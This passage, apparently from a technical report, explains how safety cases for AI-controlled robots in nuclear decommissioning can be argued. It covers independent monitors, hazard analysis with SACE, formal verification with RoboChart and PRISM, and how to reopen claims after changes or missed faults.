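The supervisor's picture and stop command also share a link, so if the monitor runs on a computer in the control room, one broken cable disables all three. The monitor has to be at the robot, with its own sensor and preferably its own power supply. A second AI planner would not provide much independence either, because two neural networks trained on the same pictures may both fail to recognise the same rusty bracket.

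The team can use these figures to see how much its case depends on the planner. The sandbox's advice is to assume that a learned planner fails. Taken literally, this means that all 500 movements in a job would move the arm towards the wall. With separate sensors, the expected number of collisions is 500 × 0.00005 = 0.025 per job, or one every 40 jobs. With the shared sensor, it is about one per job. These aren't forecasts, because no planner that bad would get through the trials. But if one collision every 40 jobs would be unacceptable, the case depends on the planner working, and nobody can quantify how reliably it will. The team could instead limit the arm's speed and force so that a collision can't damage the wall.

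Adelard describes three types of monitor for a learned controller. An *environment monitor* checks that conditions, such as the light level in the vessel, match those the controller was developed for. A *health monitor* checks for signs of trouble inside the controller, such as low confidence. A *behaviour monitor* checks the controller's outputs.

Health monitors are the weakest basis for a claim, because they usually depend on the controller they are checking. A controller that reports 95% confidence won't necessarily be right 95 times out of 100, and Adelard advises against using such a score in reliability calculations. Environment monitors are better when the condition is easy to measure, but it is hard to measure whether a picture resembles the training pictures. A force or distance limit on the output works regardless of how the controller reached its decision, but a tight limit may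 also stop the controller from doing the things that made it worth using.

### The robotic glovebox

The sandbox covered two ways of using AI with robot arms in a glovebox. In one, a person drove the arms and the AI pushed back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI carried out the task while a person supervised from a distance.

For the second arrangement, participants decided that the most important change was to replace the ordinary glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arms could exert in a fault. They also suggested using a conventional system to check each movement and a separate monitor to detect unintended results, such as more dust or waste than expected. If the AI failed, the system should go to a safe state automatically and give the operator enough time to make an informed decision.

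A strong container lets engineers base the safety claim on steel, which is easier to justify than a claim about the AI. Unfortunately, they can't rebuild an existing reactor vessel or a 60-year-old glovebox to provide one. ONR and the Environment Agency acknowledge that some of the proposed controls may suit only new designs.

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed safety case, developed as an input to ONR's sandbox work. The case covers a real glovebox with two robot arms and a hypothetical AI system that would identify, cut, clean and package radioactive samples. It follows SACE, a University of York method for autonomous systems in complex environments.

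The team had completed two of SACE's eight stages. They had described where and how the robot would operate, and identified hazardous situations. In the second stage, engineers go through each decision the robot makes and compare the actual situation with the robot's model of it. Hazards arise where the two differ. In one example, an arm carrying an object keeps moving although its own mounting frame is in the way.

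The same analysis for the last bolt in the running example looks like this:

| | Robot believes the bolt is in | Robot believes the bolt is out |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt is in | It undoes the bolt, as planned | It pulls against the bolt and may bend the mounting |
| Bolt is out | It searches for a bolt while one arm carries the whole weight | It lifts the component, as planned |

An ordinary failure analysis could miss both hazards, because every part of the robot is working. There are many combinations to consider, so Mulvana and colleagues rated each outcome for severity and concentrated on those that could hurt someone. In the running example, nobody is inside to get hurt, so the rating also has to include damage to the vessel and a stuck robot.

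The work showed that engineers could apply the first two stages to nuclear equipment and find hazards that depend on the robot's beliefs. It didn't show that the glovebox was safe, because the AI was imaginary and six stages remained. SACE also gave no way to check that the engineers had considered every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review. A glovebox is a fairly easy case for peer review because its lighting, pressure and humidity are controlled. Reviewers would be more likely to overlook a relevant condition in a damaged reactor.

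### Whether software can support a safety claim

The 2019 workshop in Manchester found that nuclear operators usually make no safety claim on software. With interlocks in place and nobody in the room, software can fail without hurting anyone. This policy is sensible when hardware can prevent harm, and it fits the sandbox's advice to assume that AI fails.

But hardware can't detect that a component has sagged after the supervisor approved a lift, because no latch or clutch can compare a new scan with an old one. Software has to make that comparison and cancel the approval. If the team makes no claim on that software, it has to rely on the supervisor to notice the sag.

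Verification researchers reply that some software can support a claim if engineers check it mathematically. A test covers only the situations that the tester tries. In *formal verification*, engineers write a precise model of the software and use a program to check every sequence of events that the model allows. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation.

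A small controller supervises the robot. If the dose rate rises above a first threshold, the robot slows down. Above a second threshold, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. If the battery runs low, it ends the mission. The researchers modelled the controller in RoboChart, a notation for robot software, to check that the rules work as intended. They used the tool PRISM to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes.

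PRISM does the arithmetic correctly, but its result is only as accurate as the probabilities someone enters. If the dose rate has a 1% chance of exceeding the second threshold at each of the four points, the chance of finishing the patrol without an emergency stop is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If the real chance at each point is 3%, the chance of finishing without a stop falls to 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

The rules may also be wrong. Abeywickrama and colleagues have the robot stop where the radiation is highest. To prevent unsafe overrides, it ignores the operator there and while it is moving slowly. Even if the controller were proved to follow these rules, the robot would use up its dose budget while it waited, and an operator who could see a clear way out couldn't use it. Formal verification can show that software meets a requirement, but engineers still have to decide whether the requirement is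 safe.

The work robot needs a different model, because its supervisor has to take over to undo the first bolt. A useful requirement would be that the arm never follows an automatic command while the supervisor has control. The checking program might find a sequence in which the supervisor takes over, the link fails for half a second, the robot restarts in automatic mode, and the link returns while the supervisor is pushing the joystick. A tester might never try those events in that order.

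This works for a controller with a few modes and written rules, and it would also work for the agent described earlier, whose beliefs and plans are readable. A neural network has no such rules, so the team would verify the monitor around it instead. The team also has to test whether the model matches the real robot. If the model assumes that a stop command always arrives, the proof doesn't cover a broken cable.

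Abeywickrama and colleagues also use their software to turn PRISM's results into a safety-case diagram of claims and evidence. The software redraws the relevant parts when a result changes, which should prevent the safety case from relying on an old calculation, but it doesn't check whether the argument is sound. Engineers still have to link the RoboChart results by hand. The researchers carried out only the design stage of their method, so its procedures for a robot in service remain a proposal.

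### Changes after approval

Engineers can often show that a correction to conventional software affects only one part of the program, and repeat only the relevant tests. This rarely works for a neural network. Adelard warns that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the result. If the supplier retrains the work robot's vision system to recognise rusty bolts, the system may get worse at recognising clean ones. The team therefore has to repeat all the tests on the new version.

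Participants in ONR and the Environment Agency's sandbox recommended locking the AI's algorithms and controlling every modification. They also advised that when an AI system moves to a new operation, teams should assume the existing training data are inadequate unless someone can show otherwise. Because small changes in lighting or temperature can affect performance, some tests normally done at the factory may have to be done on site.

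A change can reopen the case even if nobody touches the software. The table gives some examples.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Before the next job |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the vision system | Every claim that depends on recognising an object | Repeat all the tests of that system |
| Someone fits brighter lamps in the vessel | Recognition of objects, and the measured position error | Repeat the position checks and a sample of recognition tests on site |
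| The owner of the safety case considers raising the force limit | The strength of the bolts, the mounting and the gripper | Recalculate the loads and test the clutch at the new setting |
| The arm touches the wall 25 mm earlier than predicted | The 20 mm allowance for error | Find the cause, then scan again or increase the clearance |
| A new supervisor joins | The detection rate from the trials | Train the person and run planted faults |

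Abeywickrama and colleagues propose managing this by linking each claim to its evidence and to an estimate of the work needed to replace that evidence. When a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the software marks the affected claim as reopened. Engineers then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and start with those that matter most for safety or take the least work. A team could do much of this in a spreadsheet, but it should decide in advance which reopened claims stop the job, so that nobody has to make that decision while the robot is holding a component.

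The team can also use operating records to check the original claims. After each job, it can search the logs for faults and count how many the supervisor missed at the time. If the supervisor detects 95% of faults, the expected number of misses in 40 faults is two. The probability of five or more misses would be only about 4.8%, so five misses would be a reasonable point at which to reopen the claim.

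Fewer recorded misses don't necessarily show that the supervision is safe, because the team can count only the faults it finds. If a wrench slipped without leaving a trace in the log, the team wouldn't count it as either a detection or a miss. Someone other than the supervisor should therefore watch a sample of the recorded video, including jobs in which nothing seemed to go wrong.
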